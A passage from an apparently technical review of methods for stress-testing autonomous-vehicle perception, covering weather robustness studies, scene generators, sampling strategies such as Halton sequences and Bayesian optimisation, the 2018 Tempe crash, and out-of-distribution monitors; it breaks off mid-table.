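Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors, including YOLOv8, YOLO11 and the transformer-based DETR, on 12,424 pictures taken on clear days. They then tested them on ACDC without further training. Their measure is mean average precision (mAP), which combines missed objects and false detections into one score per class and averages over cars, buses, trucks and people. The loss is

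$$\text{Drop} = \frac{\mathrm{mAP}_{\text{clear}} - \mathrm{mAP}_{\text{weather}}}{\mathrm{mAP}_{\text{clear}}} \times 100\%$$

The largest drop was 62.90%, at night. This means that the detector's score fell to 37% of its clear-day value, not that it missed 63% of the objects. Averaged over the adverse conditions, DETR kept about 69% of its clear-day score, the smallest share of the five detectors. Detection worsened most for buses and least for cars.

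Mahin and colleagues go too far in attributing the losses solely to the change in conditions. The clear pictures come from BDD100K and the adverse ones from another collection, so the cameras and roads changed along with the weather. Clear-day pictures from the same roads as the adverse ones would have given a cleaner baseline. Some classes also have very few examples. The night set contains 2,000 cars but only 22 trucks, and each class counts equally in the average. The detector was also not trained on night pictures, which a manufacturer would include.

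A camera can be the weaker sensor in daylight as well. In *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of highway work zones, a camera-only detector scored 44.04 out of 100 at night and a LiDAR detector 81.55. The LiDAR detector was also ahead by day, so darkness does not explain the whole gap. (One can't subtract the night scores from the day scores, because the night test leaves out buses, motorcycles and pedestrians.)

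Conditions can also combine. *Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles in Off-Road Environment Using Deep Learning* (2025) reports that night lowered the scores of several segmentation networks by between 1 and 6 percentage points on a test track. Night combined with dust from a passing pickup lowered one network's score by about 21 points. Both test sets included good-quality images, so the drop on the poor-quality images alone was presumably larger. A search that varies darkness and dust one at a time could miss the largest drops.

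Glare and distance are harder to quantify. ACDC has no category for a low sun, and Mahin and colleagues group their results by weather and class, which would hide a decline with distance like YOLO's. The best-known evidence on glare is still the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, in which the camera failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017).

### Other ways to make the picture

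Researchers have since used several other kinds of scene generator, which differ in what the tester can control and in whether the labels are certain to be correct.

| Generator | What the tester controls | Label | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted car | Car model, position, background, overall brightness | Exact class and box | Light and shadow on the car do not match the road |
| Photo filter | Strength of the effect | Same as the original photograph | Fog has no depth, and rain leaves the road dry |
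| Image-to-image network | Target condition, such as snow | Same as the original, if every object survives | The network erases, moves or invents objects |
| Game or flight simulator | Positions, models, time, weather, camera | Exact, from the simulator's geometry | Surfaces, light and sensor noise are simplified |
| Neural rendering of a recorded drive | Camera path, positions of separate objects | Boxes from the recording, moved with the objects | The original lighting remains, and views far from the recorded path break up |
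| Diffusion model | A text description or a layout of boxes | The requested layout, with no guarantee that the picture matches | Objects are missing, extra or misplaced |
| World model, which generates video in response to driving actions | Opening frames and actions | Usually none that is exact | Objects change or vanish between frames |

Filtering existing photos takes the least work. Tian and colleagues built DeepTest, which alters real driving pictures and feeds them to networks that output a steering angle. It changes brightness by adding a constant to every pixel, changes contrast by multiplying every pixel by a constant, and adds fog and rain with Photoshop effects. Since the correct steering angle should hardly change with the weather, DeepTest reports an error when the squared difference between the network's angle on an altered picture and the human driver's angle exceeds λ times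 the network's average squared error on the original pictures. The tester chooses λ, and a smaller value gives more false alarms.

Tian and colleagues found thousands of errors in three networks from a public driving competition. The mean squared error was 0.41 on the pictures that broke the rule and 0.035 on their originals, but a gap was bound to appear because the researchers had picked those pictures for their large errors. The main experiments used brightness settings from +10 to +100 and contrast factors from 1.2 to 3.0, so they tested pictures that were too bright or too harsh but no dark ones.

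Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, objected that DeepTest's fog looked like smoke over a dimmed photograph and its rain like lines drawn on top. When a network fails on such a picture, it is unclear whether the network or the test is at fault. They instead used an image-to-image network, which encodes a clear picture in a form meant to be independent of the weather, then decodes it as a snowy or rainy one. Training required 1,000 video frames of each kind of weather, but no matched pictures of the same road in different weather. It also penalised the network if translating a picture to snow and back did not restore the original. This makes the network less likely to lose objects, but it can still do so.

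The results show why test images need more than a realistic look. In generated rain, one steering network, Autumn, changed its angle by more than 10 degrees on 5,279 pictures, and on all of them the change exceeded 40 degrees. According to Tian and colleagues, angles in this dataset stay within 25 degrees either way, so these changes covered most of the range. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn did badly because it has no memory of earlier frames. Another possible cause is that the generator translated each frame separately. Autumn works from optical flow, the apparent motion between consecutive frames. If the generator drew the rain differently each time, the flow would have been largely meaningless, and the test would have measured the effect of inconsistencies between the generated frames.

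Diffusion and world models produce more convincing images and make this kind of problem harder to notice. If a tester requests a car at 60 metres in fog and the model generates an empty road, a detector that correctly reports no car is recorded as missing one. A second detector could check the images, but it might reject the foggy ones that are hardest to read, which are the ones the tester wanted. Simulators avoid this problem because they store every object's position before rendering.

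### Scenic and the comparison of noon with midnight

With many objects in a scene, choosing each variable independently produces nonsense, such as cars that overlap or face sideways across the road. Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2018), in *Scenic*, introduced a programming language for this problem. A Scenic program describes a distribution of scenes, and each run draws one at random. Two lines are enough for a simple case:

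```
ego = Car
Car offset by (-10, 10) @ (20, 40)
```

The first line places the car that carries the camera. The second places another car 20 to 40 metres ahead and up to 10 metres to either side, with every position in that rectangle equally likely. Scenic fills in anything the program leaves out with a sensible default, so both cars face along the road. The tester can add conditions that must hold either always or with at least a given probability. Scenic discards scenes that break these conditions and generates new ones, which took at most a few seconds per scene in reasonable cases. Dreossi and colleagues built Scenic into VERIFAI as one way to define the feature space. The expanded *Scenic* (2020) also covers tests in which the vehicle reacts to what it detects.

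Scenic relies on a simulator to render images. Fremont and colleagues used the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which let them set the time of day and choose from 14 types of weather. They trained the SqueezeDet detector on 4,000 images of general traffic, then tested it on sunny scenes at noon and rainy scenes at midnight. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that match a real car, and recall is the share of real cars that the detector finds.

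| Test scenes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| General | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Noon, sunny | 85.7% | 94.3% |
| Midnight, rainy | 72.8% | 92.8% |

The detector found almost as many cars on a rainy night as at noon, but its ratio of wrong boxes to correct ones was more than twice as high as at noon. Since time and weather changed together, the comparison cannot separate the effect of darkness from that of rain. Fremont and colleagues suspect that the training set had too few rainy nights.

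For a braking system, a second box on a real car might do no harm, unlike a box on an empty road. In at least one error in the general scenes, the detector reported a single car as three, which looks like the harmless kind.

Fremont and colleagues used Scenic to find out why. They kept most of that scene fixed, varied the rest, and generated 150 pictures for each variation. Precision rose from 33.3% on the original picture to 80.3% when they varied the car's model and colour, but only to 50.5% when they varied the background, so the background had little to do with the error. Distance did contribute to it. With the viewing angle held constant, precision was 58.9% for cars at any distance and 52.4% for cars close to the camera. Nearby cars were harder here, whereas YOLO had done worse as the car moved away.

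## Choosing which scenes to test

SqueezeDet had a blind spot towards the right of the road, while YOLO did worse as the car moved away, so a tester can't know in advance which part of the semantic feature space contains the failures. With ten settings per variable, the three-variable cube contains 1,000 scenes, but the ten continuous variables of the 2018 scene generator give ten billion, which is too many to test. A program called a sampler therefore chooses which scenes to render. Passive samplers choose scenes without using earlier test results, while active samplers use those results to choose the next scene.

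### Spreading the tests evenly

Uniform random sampling makes every point in the space equally likely. It needs only the range of each variable, and its yield is easy to interpret. If failing scenes make up 1% of the space, about one test in a hundred will fail, however many variables there are. The method's weakness is that random points clump. If one divides the space into 100 equal cells and draws 100 random points, about 37 cells will be empty on average.

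Two measures describe how evenly a set X of m points fills the space. Both consider every box B with sides parallel to the axes. Discrepancy is the largest difference between a box's share of the points and its share of the volume:

$$D(X) = \sup_{B} \left| \frac{\#(X \cap B)}{m} - \mathrm{vol}(B) \right|$$

Dispersion is the volume of the largest box that contains no points:

$$\mathrm{disp}(X) = \sup\,\{\mathrm{vol}(B) : X \cap B = \emptyset\}$$

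Discrepancy is the largest difference, over all boxes in the space, between the fraction of test points a box holds and the fraction of the space it fills. If a box that fills a quarter of the space holds 40 of 100 points, the discrepancy is at least 0.15. Dispersion is the volume of the largest empty box, as a fraction of the space, so it never exceeds the discrepancy. Dispersion is the more direct measure for finding bugs, because any failing region that contains a box larger than the dispersion must also contain a test point.

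Low-discrepancy sequences keep both numbers small. Dreossi and colleagues used two of them in 2017, the Halton sequence and the lattice sequence. To get the i-th Halton value, one writes i in a prime base, reverses the digits and puts them after the point. Each variable has its own prime. In bases 2 and 3, the first six points are:

| i | Base 2 | Reversed | First coordinate | Base 3 | Reversed | Second coordinate |
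|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.01 | 1/4 | 2 | 0.2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 11 | 0.11 | 3/4 | 10 | 0.01 | 1/9 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.001 | 1/8 | 11 | 0.11 | 4/9 |
| 5 | 101 | 0.101 | 5/8 | 12 | 0.21 | 7/9 |
| 6 | 110 | 0.011 | 3/8 | 20 | 0.02 | 2/9 |

The first coordinate divides its range into halves, then quarters, then eighths, and the second into thirds, then ninths. New points fall in the gaps between old ones, so the tester can stop whenever the results settle and doesn't need to choose the number of tests beforehand.

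The Halton sequence works less well with many variables. With fourteen variables, its bases are normally the first fourteen primes, the last two of which are 41 and 43. In those two coordinates, the first 40 points are (i/41, i/43). The two values are almost equal, so the points lie near the diagonal and leave the rest of the square empty. Filling the square takes well over a thousand more points.

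A lattice sequence needs a fixed number of points m and an irrational number α for each variable after the first. The i-th point is

$$\left(\frac{i}{m},\ \{i\alpha_1\},\ \dots,\ \{i\alpha_{n-1}\}\right)$$

where the curly brackets mean "keep only the part after the decimal point". With m = 5 and α = √2 − 1, the points are (0.2, 0.41), (0.4, 0.83), (0.6, 0.24), (0.8, 0.66) and (1, 0.07). The first coordinate moves steadily from one end to the other, so a run that stops halfway has tested only half of that variable's range.

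Testing evenly spaced scenes makes a cluster of failures hard to miss, but finding an isolated failure still takes luck. Dreossi and colleagues tried both a Halton sequence and a regular grid in their experiment with cows on the road. Both revealed the same cluster of misclassified scenes, but only one also revealed an isolated error.

Halton and lattice points suit continuous variables. For on-off features, such as whether there is a second car, *Paracosm* (Majumdar, Mathur and colleagues, 2019), a framework for testing simulated vehicles, defines coverage differently. For a chosen small number k, the tests must include every combination of on-off settings for every set of k features. Twenty features have more than a million combinations, but about 110 random tests will include every combination for every set of three with 99% probability. These tests may still miss a failure that requires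 four particular features at once.

### A cheap stand-in for the network

The 2017 error maps of AlexNet and Inception-v3 are surrogate classifiers, simple functions that predict a network's answer from the scene variables, without a picture. Dreossi and colleagues build one in a loop:

1. Sample points from the feature space, generate the pictures and record the network's answers.
2. Interpolate between these answers to get the surrogate.
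3. Sample a fresh set of points and compare the surrogate's answers with the network's.
4. If they disagree on more than a chosen share of the points, add more samples to the first set and interpolate again.

The maps used lattice points, and their errors on random scenes were 8.67% for AlexNet and 17.33% for Inception-v3. The loop is not guaranteed to end, although Dreossi and colleagues report that in practice it always reached the error they specified. It could run for a very long time on a network whose mistakes are scattered finely through the space.

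The error rate can also mislead when failures are rare. If a detector fails in 1% of scenes, a surrogate that always predicts success is wrong only 1% of the time but finds none of the failures. Even for Inception-v3, always predicting "car" would have been more accurate than the interpolation if the network missed fewer than 17% of the cars. The share of known failures that the surrogate predicts would be a better measure.

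### Letting earlier results guide the search

An active sampler needs a score for how close each test came to failing, such as the robustness value of a simulation or the detector's confidence in an image. I assume that a lower score means the system came closer to failing.

Simulated annealing starts from one scene and tries a small random change. It keeps the change if the score falls. If the score rises by Δ, it keeps the change anyway with probability

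$$e^{-\Delta/T}$$

where T is a "temperature" that falls during the search. A change that raises the score by 1 has a 37% chance of acceptance at T = 1, but less than 1% at T = 0.2. The early tolerance lets the search climb out of small dips. It remains a local method, however, and where the score is flat it wanders at random. (Dreossi and colleagues list simulated annealing among VERIFAI's passive samplers, which is odd, because in its usual form it can't work without a score.)

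Majumdar and colleagues measured the effect of adding annealing. They simulated a neural network driving a car from camera images, with a pedestrian crossing the road ahead. They varied the pedestrian's walking speed from 2 to 10 metres per second, and the car's distance when the pedestrian set off from 30 to 60 metres. Each strategy had 100 simulations. The strategies with annealing used 85 of them for random or Halton points, then took three annealing steps from each of the five most promising scenes.

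| Starting points | What the annealing looked for | Dispersion | Simulations with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No annealing | 0.092 | 7% |
| Halton | No annealing | 0.041 | 10% |
| Random | Faster collisions | 0.109 | 13% |
| Halton | Faster collisions | 0.043 | 20% |
| Random | Closer near misses | 0.126 | 13% |
| Halton | Closer near misses | 0.043 | 13% |

The Halton points clearly left smaller gaps. If the largest empty box were square on the unit scale, it would shrink from about 2.4 metres per second by 9 metres to 1.6 by 6. But the difference between ten collisions and seven, in 100 simulations each, could easily be chance, so the table is better evidence that Halton sampling covers the space more evenly than that it finds more collisions.

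The 20% figure is harder to dismiss, but it overstates the number of distinct problems. A search for faster collisions starts from scenes that already ended in a collision, so many of the additional failures it finds are probably variants of crashes the tester already had. Starting from near misses avoids this. The range of walking speeds also matters, because 10 metres per second is an elite sprinter's pace and the network had trained only on pedestrians moving at 1 metre per second.

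The cross-entropy method draws a batch of, say, 100 scenes from a probability distribution, keeps the ten with the lowest scores, adjusts the distribution to fit those ten, and draws again. The samples soon concentrate where the detector does badly. The tester has to choose a family of distributions, and a poor choice can hide failures. Suppose a detector misses cars at the far left and the far right of the road. A single bell curve fitted to both groups is centred on the middle, where the detector works. If one group dominates an early batch, the curve shifts to that side and the search may never return to the other.

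### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation suits tests that are expensive, because it spends some computation on choosing each one. Dreossi and colleagues proposed it in 2017 for finding scenes in which a detector's score is low. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score of an untested scene u and also gives the uncertainty of that prediction. After t tests with scores y, the prediction and its variance are

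$$\mu_t(u) = k_t(u)\,(K_t + s^2 I)^{-1}\,y$$

$$\sigma_t^2(u) = k(u,u) - k_t(u)\,(K_t + s^2 I)^{-1}\,k_t(u)^{\top}$$

The kernel k measures how similar two scenes are. The vector k_t(u) contains the similarities between u and the scenes tested so far, the matrix K_t contains the similarities among those scenes, I is the identity matrix, and s² is the variance of the noise in the scores. The prediction is a weighted sum of past scores, in which scenes similar to u usually get the most weight. The uncertainty is small near tested scenes and large far from them.

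The lower-confidence-bound rule then picks the next scene:

$$u_{t+1} = \arg\min_{u}\ \left[\mu_t(u) - \sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma_t(u)\right]$$

The rule can select a scene because its predicted score is low (exploitation) or because the prediction is uncertain (exploration), and β sets the balance. Suppose scene A lies near a known failure and has a predicted score of 0.30 with an uncertainty of 0.05, while scene B lies in an untested area and has a predicted score of 0.60 with an uncertainty of 0.30. If √β is 1, the lower bounds are 0.25 for A and 0.30 for B, so the rule picks A. If √β is 2, they are 0.20 and 0, so it picks B. With a small β, the search can keep testing scenes near one known failure, while a very large β makes it an inefficient way to cover untested areas.

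The usual kernels assume that similar scenes have similar scores. This is reasonable for a detector's confidence but doubtful for a whole vehicle's robustness value, which can jump when the obstacle moves sideways, as it did in the braking study. Backgrounds and car models have no natural order, so someone must decide how similar a forest is to a car park. The computation also grows roughly with the cube of the number of tests, so the plain version is impractical for tens of thousands of pictures.

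The 2017 proposal used Halton sampling to make its error maps, so it doesn't measure how many tests the rule saves. Some evidence comes from *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025), which applied the approach to a motion planner rather than a perception system. The search found failures in different types of critical zone that a thorough baseline analysis had already identified, so it had not settled in just one of them.

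### How many failures each sampler finds

The augmentation study of 2018 offers a direct comparison on pictures. The detector was SqueezeDet, trained on 1,500 generated road scenes, with precision and recall of about 98% on new random ones. Dreossi and colleagues counted a picture as a counterexample if either measure fell below 75% on that picture. They ran each sampler for 10,000 iterations, one picture per iteration:

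| Sampler | Counterexamples in 10,000 iterations |
|---|---|
| Uniform random | 103 |
| Halton | 287 |
| Uniform random, with counterexamples kept a minimum distance apart | 96 |
| Random, biased towards features of past failures | 329 |

Elsewhere in the study, Dreossi and colleagues give the average time to find one counterexample as 30 seconds for uniform sampling, 55 with the minimum distance and 92 for Halton. By this measure Halton is the slowest of the three, although it found nearly three times as many failures as uniform sampling in the same number of iterations. They attribute the longer times to more diverse failures taking more iterations to find, which is hard to reconcile with the counts in the table. The two sets of figures seem to describe different runs, and one can't combine them into a single ranking.

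The Halton count is surprising. In a long run, uniform sampling and any sampler that covers the space evenly should both hit failing scenes in proportion to the volume those scenes occupy. Chance would move a count of 103 by only about ten either way. I suspect the extra failures come from unevenness in the Halton run, perhaps in how the sequence handled fourteen variables or chose among backgrounds and car models. If so, another detector or scene generator might not show the same advantage.

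The biased sampler found 329 failures because Dreossi and colleagues restricted its search to parts of the space with features common among failures from earlier uniform sampling. Backgrounds that recurred in those earlier failures included an indoor car park and a narrow bridge in a forest. This is an efficient way to collect more failures of a known kind, but the 10,000 iterations don't include the uniform sampling that revealed the pattern.

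Neither comparison included the cross-entropy method, but the failures it found were more severe than those from uniform sampling. SqueezeDet averaged 62% precision and 74% recall on counterexamples from uniform sampling, but only 37% and 49% on those from the cross-entropy method. Counting failures would miss this difference, which could matter a great deal for a vehicle that needs to find every car in the scene.

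### How VERIFAI connects the parts

VERIFAI lets the tester change the sampler without rebuilding the rest of the test. A Scenic program, or a simple list of ranges, defines the feature space. The sampler picks a point, and VERIFAI sends it over a network to the simulator. The simulator runs the vehicle with its actual perception and control software and returns the trajectory. A monitor checks the trajectory against the specification, written in metric temporal logic (a close relative of STL), and computes the robustness value. An active sampler uses this value to choose its next point. VERIFAI also stores each failing scene in an error table for later analysis.

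Because VERIFAI treats the simulator as a black box, it can work with different simulators, or several at once. Passive sampling draws scenes directly from a Scenic program's distribution, so common scenes appear more often than rare ones. Active sampling does not follow that distribution, so the share of its tests that fail does not estimate how often the vehicle would fail under it.

Dreossi and colleagues found the crash near the traffic cones through an active search. Their sampler varied the objects' positions and orientations, the broken-down vehicle's colour, and the test car's speed and reaction time. It used the robustness value to guide the search and arrived at the orange vehicle, so nobody had to suspect beforehand that the colour would matter.

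*ScenicRules* (2026) combines the VERIFAI toolkit with a multi-armed bandit, a sampler that divides its tests between options that have already produced failures and options it has rarely tried. The benchmark has 200 common driving scenarios and 27 based on collision reports, with 30 samples for each. Together, the two driving programs under test broke every rule in the benchmark at least once. A bandit can learn little from 30 samples, so the variety of scenarios probably contributed more to this result than the sampler did.

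### Starting from near misses

*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) presents Foresee, a tool that looks for the nearly unsafe moments that safe drives often contain. It records a drive without collisions, projects where the car and nearby road users were heading, and ranks the points at which their paths came closest to a conflict. It then reruns a clip around each of the top four points four times with a small change, such as swapping the nearest vehicle for another model or altering its steering.

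Naziri and Stocco tested two driving systems that combine cameras and LiDAR, InterFuser and TransFuser, in the CARLA simulator. For comparison, they chose the clips at random, or with SelfOracle, a program that flags camera images unlike those it was trained on. With ten-second clips and about 1,800 tests per method, the average results were:

| How the clips were chosen | Collisions | Collisions per 100 simulations |
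|---|---|---|
| Random | 53 | 2.9 |
| SelfOracle | 88 | 4.9 |
| Foresee | 122 | 6.7 |

Most of the gain came from InterFuser, where Foresee found 94 collisions and random choice 33. With TransFuser the counts were 28 and 21, and Naziri and Stocco describe the effect as very small. They also ran an exhaustive search on InterFuser, with a clip around nearly every second of each drive. It produced 233 collisions in 66.5 hours, while Foresee's 94 took 6.4 hours. Foresee therefore suits a limited computing budget, but it leaves many failures behind. (Some of the 233 may be repeats, because the clips overlapped.)

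These searches varied the traffic but not the lighting. In a separate test, Naziri and Stocco reran 776 clips in heavy cloud, fog and rain, changing only the weather, and 46 ended in a collision. All came from drives that had been safe in clear weather. However, CARLA runs vary somewhat between repetitions, so rerunning the same clips in clear weather would show how many of the 46 collisions were due to the weather.

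### Saving simulations, and learning to search

Running some tests in a simpler simulator can also reduce the average time per test. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) uses a detailed simulator together with a simple one that runs 1.8 to 4 times as fast. It first runs a set of scenes in both and trains a classifier to predict when the two will give the same result on whether the vehicle fails. An evolutionary search then proposes new scenes by combining and altering the most dangerous ones so far, while keeping the set varied. If the classifier predicts the same result for a scene, it runs in the fast simulator, and otherwise in the detailed one.

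Three driving scenarios, including emergency braking for a pedestrian, were used to test a search that uses a classifier to choose between a faster simulator and a detailed one. On average, it found 2.1 times as many failures confirmed in the detailed simulator as a search using the detailed simulator alone, and 1.6 times as many as a search with a surrogate model that predicts test results. Choosing between the simulators at random did worse, so the gain depends on the classifier and not just on having a faster simulator.

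The braking tests used LiDAR, and applying the method to cameras would take some care. In the braking scenario, the fast simulator gives the driving software the true positions of obstacles, as the perfect detector does in the Berkeley algorithm, so it can't reveal a crash caused by a missed object. The classifier would have to learn where perception is likely to fail and send those scenes to the detailed simulator. To do this, it would need lighting as one of its inputs.

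*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, lists reinforcement learning among the current search methods. In this method, a program controls part of the scene, such as another driver or the sensor noise, and receives a reward when the vehicle under test comes close to a crash. Warner and colleagues used it to stress test a truck planner. It caused far more collisions than random noise, but a fair comparison with Foresee would have to count any simulations used to train the program. The survey identifies balancing danger and plausibility as the central difficulty, because a program rewarded only for crashes may learn to produce traffic that could never occur.

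A language model can also propose tests, as in Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' work on control systems. In their transmission example, each test is a short list of throttle and brake values, and the simulator's response is fairly predictable. A road scene has many more variables, and the response also depends on a detector whose weaknesses the language model may have no information about. Success on a transmission is therefore weak evidence that the approach would find perception failures.

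## Objects the detector was never trained on

If a scene generator contains only cars and roads, the search may find cars that the detector misses, but it can't test whether the detector misses other objects, such as sofas. An object can be unfamiliar to the detector in two ways. It may belong to a class the detector knows but appear in a setting that the training images did not cover, such as a car in the middle of a dim road. Or it may belong to a novel class, which is absent from the training labels, so any specific label the detector gives it will be wrong.

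The Berkeley studies mostly test known classes in unfamiliar settings. The 2018 scene generator by Dreossi and colleagues varies the car model, but the correct label is always "car". The missed traffic cones in the VERIFAI study are similar, since only the orange car behind them was unusual.

Whether a class is novel depends on the detector's training. Traffic cones were a known class for VERIFAI's network, but *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (Rai, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) uses them as unknown obstacles, along with dustbins and tricycles, because the networks it tests never saw such objects in training.

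### A cow detector and a deer

The cow experiment of Dreossi and colleagues shows the gap clearly. A simulated car follows a fixed route, and a small network labels each camera picture "cow" or "not cow". The car brakes when the label is "cow". The specification is

$$\varphi = G\,(\lVert s_{\mathrm{car}} - s_{\mathrm{cow}} \rVert > 0)$$

which means that the car's position never coincides with the cow's. The search varied only the cow's position, rotation and colour, and the collisions it found were all with cows.

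Suppose a deer stands on the road. The network correctly labels the picture "not cow", so its measured accuracy does not fall, but the car drives on and hits the deer. The search would never simulate this run, because the generator contains no deer. Adding one would not be enough, because the specification mentions only the distance to the cow. The run would still satisfy it, with a positive robustness value.

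If the network mistook the deer for a cow, the car would brake and the error would prevent a crash. A more accurate cow detector could therefore make the car more dangerous. Retraining the network on the cows it missed would not make the car brake for deer.

### What a search over novel classes needs

The specification has to stop naming classes. "Do not hit anything solid" can be written as

$$\varphi_{\mathrm{solid}} = G_{[0,T]}\left(\min_{o \in O} \mathrm{dist}_o(t) > 0\right)$$

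where O is the set of all solid objects in the scene and dist_o(t) is the gap between the car and object o. A program can check this from the simulator's data without knowing whether an object is a deer or a sofa. The robustness value is the smallest gap to any object during the run.

The generator then needs objects from outside the training labels. In *DriveOSS*, a dataset of unknown road obstacles, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) describe two ways earlier benchmarks supply them. AnoVox places unusual objects in the CARLA simulator. LIDO (2026) inserts 3D models into real LiDAR scans and adjusts the inserted points to match each sensor. Yan and colleagues argue that insertion can't fully reproduce how real materials reflect the laser or how objects hide one another. Camera images have the same weakness if the light on an inserted object doesn't match the light on the road.

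Novel objects also make Bayesian optimisation harder, because there is no obvious way to measure how similar a ladder is to a shopping cart. One could describe each object by its height, width and contrast with the road instead of by name. The search could then move gradually from a tall, bright object to a low, dark one, and a failure would point to a range of sizes and shades in which the detector may also miss other objects.

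Testers also have to decide which objects count as anomalies. The strict track of the benchmark *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) includes any previously unseen object. That is too broad for a braking system, because a strange sculpture in a garden is not a hazard. Yan and colleagues count an object outside their 19 known classes only if it is on the drivable surface or immediately next to it, and they exclude permanent roadside fixtures such as benches and bus shelters. Rai and colleagues similarly keep only obstacles whose centre is on the road, which reduced the candidate frames in their recordings from China from 51,865 to 12,480.

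A location rule doesn't account for how harmful a collision would be. The DriveOSS obstacles include foam blocks, cardboard boxes and garbage bags, and braking hard for an empty box on a motorway may be more dangerous than driving over it. A simulator could give every object a weight and exempt the light ones from the rule. But a camera can't tell an empty box from one full of tools, so a car that avoids every heavy box will also brake for some empty ones.

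### Testing without pictures of the object

If the camera system misses a sofa, the controller receives the same input as when the system misses a car, indicating that nothing is ahead. The always-wrong detector that helps define the region of uncertainty can therefore simulate a miss of any unknown stationary object, without the need for new objects. It shows the speeds and distances from which the car would hit the object, but not whether a real detector would miss it.

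This substitution assumes that the other sensors respond to the object as they would to a car. The radar in the Simulink study was exact, but foam and dry wood reflect radar much more weakly than a car body does, so a real car might get the warning later or not at all.

The solid-object requirement also has a loophole, which is that a parked car satisfies it perfectly. So does a car that brakes for every shadow, as long as nothing runs into it. False alarms therefore need a separate requirement, for example

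$$\varphi_{\mathrm{alarm}} = G_{[0,T]}\,\bigl(\mathrm{clear}(t) \geq d \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{brake}(t) \leq b\bigr)$$

Here clear(t) is the length of free road ahead and brake(t) is the deceleration the automatic system commands. When at least d metres are free, the system must not brake harder than b. A tester should check both requirements with the same detector threshold, so that a system can't pass them at different settings.

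### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The driving software had labels for vehicles, pedestrians and bicyclists, plus "other" for unknown objects. It labelled her as follows:

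| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
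| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car first detected her from about 350 feet (107 metres) away. The software predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions, but it ignored the earlier positions whenever the label changed, so each new label left her with no history of movement. The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", so it treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

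The software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. It suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because of concerns about false alarms, then sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone, and she took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, at 39 mph.

The logged speeds allow a rough estimate of when the car could still have stopped. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and increase its braking by up to 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, a car travelling at 44.6 mph needs about 42 metres to stop. The car was about 50 metres from the point of impact when the software first labelled the pedestrian a bicycle, so a correct prediction then would probably have left enough room to stop.

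Strictly speaking, the crash was not a failure on a novel class, because the software had a "pedestrian" label, although it never applied that label to her. People crossing away from crosswalks were not new either, since Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and their operators reported meeting such pedestrians occasionally. The crash is still relevant to unknown objects because it shows that an "other" label gives little protection if the planner doesn't expect objects with that label to move.

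A test with an always-wrong detector would not have exposed this fault, since the fault depended on labels that kept changing. A falsifier could find it without any pictures, by moving an object steadily across the road and searching for sequences of labels that lead to a collision. This would test the tracking and planning software and not the camera. In the Tempe crash, the recorded labels came from radar and LiDAR. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as it is allowed to even when it can't avoid the collision. (The Tempe accident that Dreossi and colleagues simulated with VERIFAI is a different one, from March 2017, in which a driver turning left hit a self-driving car.)

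### Monitors for unfamiliar objects

No generator can include every object that might end up on a road. The main response is to add an out-of-distribution monitor, a program that runs alongside the detector and flags parts of the image that look unlike the training data. The car can then slow down without knowing what the object is.

A detector's confidence is a poor way to identify unfamiliar objects. A typical classifier divides 100% among the classes it knows, so one of them gets the largest share even when the object is a deer and the classifier was never trained on deer. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* notes that networks tend to be overconfident about objects they have never seen. Rai and colleagues tested whether low confidence could reveal such objects on Lost&Found, a set of German road scenes with small obstacles. The threshold that caught 95% of the obstacle pixels also flagged 56% of the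 ordinary pixels.

Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026), in *SAFe*, instead estimate how common each part of a picture is. Networks trained on large image collections first turn each small patch into a list of numbers z, which describes its appearance. Normalizing flows then estimate how likely z is for each known class y. (A normalizing flow is a reversible function that maps a complicated distribution onto simple bell curves, so that one can calculate probability densities exactly.) The overall likelihood is

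$$p(z) = \sum_{y} p(z \mid y)\,P(y)$$

where P(y) is the share of class y in the training data. A patch that is unlikely under every known class gets a high anomaly score. The method doesn't need examples of unknown objects, whereas many competing monitors train on a substitute set of odd objects and depend on how well that set covers the real ones.

A segmentation network called SAM 3 then divides the picture into segments, and SAFe averages the scores within each one. SAFe also gives the lowest score in the picture to every region that SAM 3 identifies as road, sidewalk, terrain, vegetation or sky.

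Most studies report a monitor's false-positive rate at 95% detection. One sets the threshold so that the monitor catches 95% of the pixels on unknown objects, then measures the share of ordinary pixels it flags. The miss rate is thus fixed at 5% of pixels, and random guessing would flag 95% of everything. Delić and colleagues compare SAFe with several earlier methods, including *RbA* (2022), which marks a region as unknown if every known class rejects it. For the ISSU rows, both methods trained on Cityscapes, a different dataset of street scenes:

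| Test set | RbA, ordinary pixels flagged | SAFe, ordinary pixels flagged |
|---|---|---|
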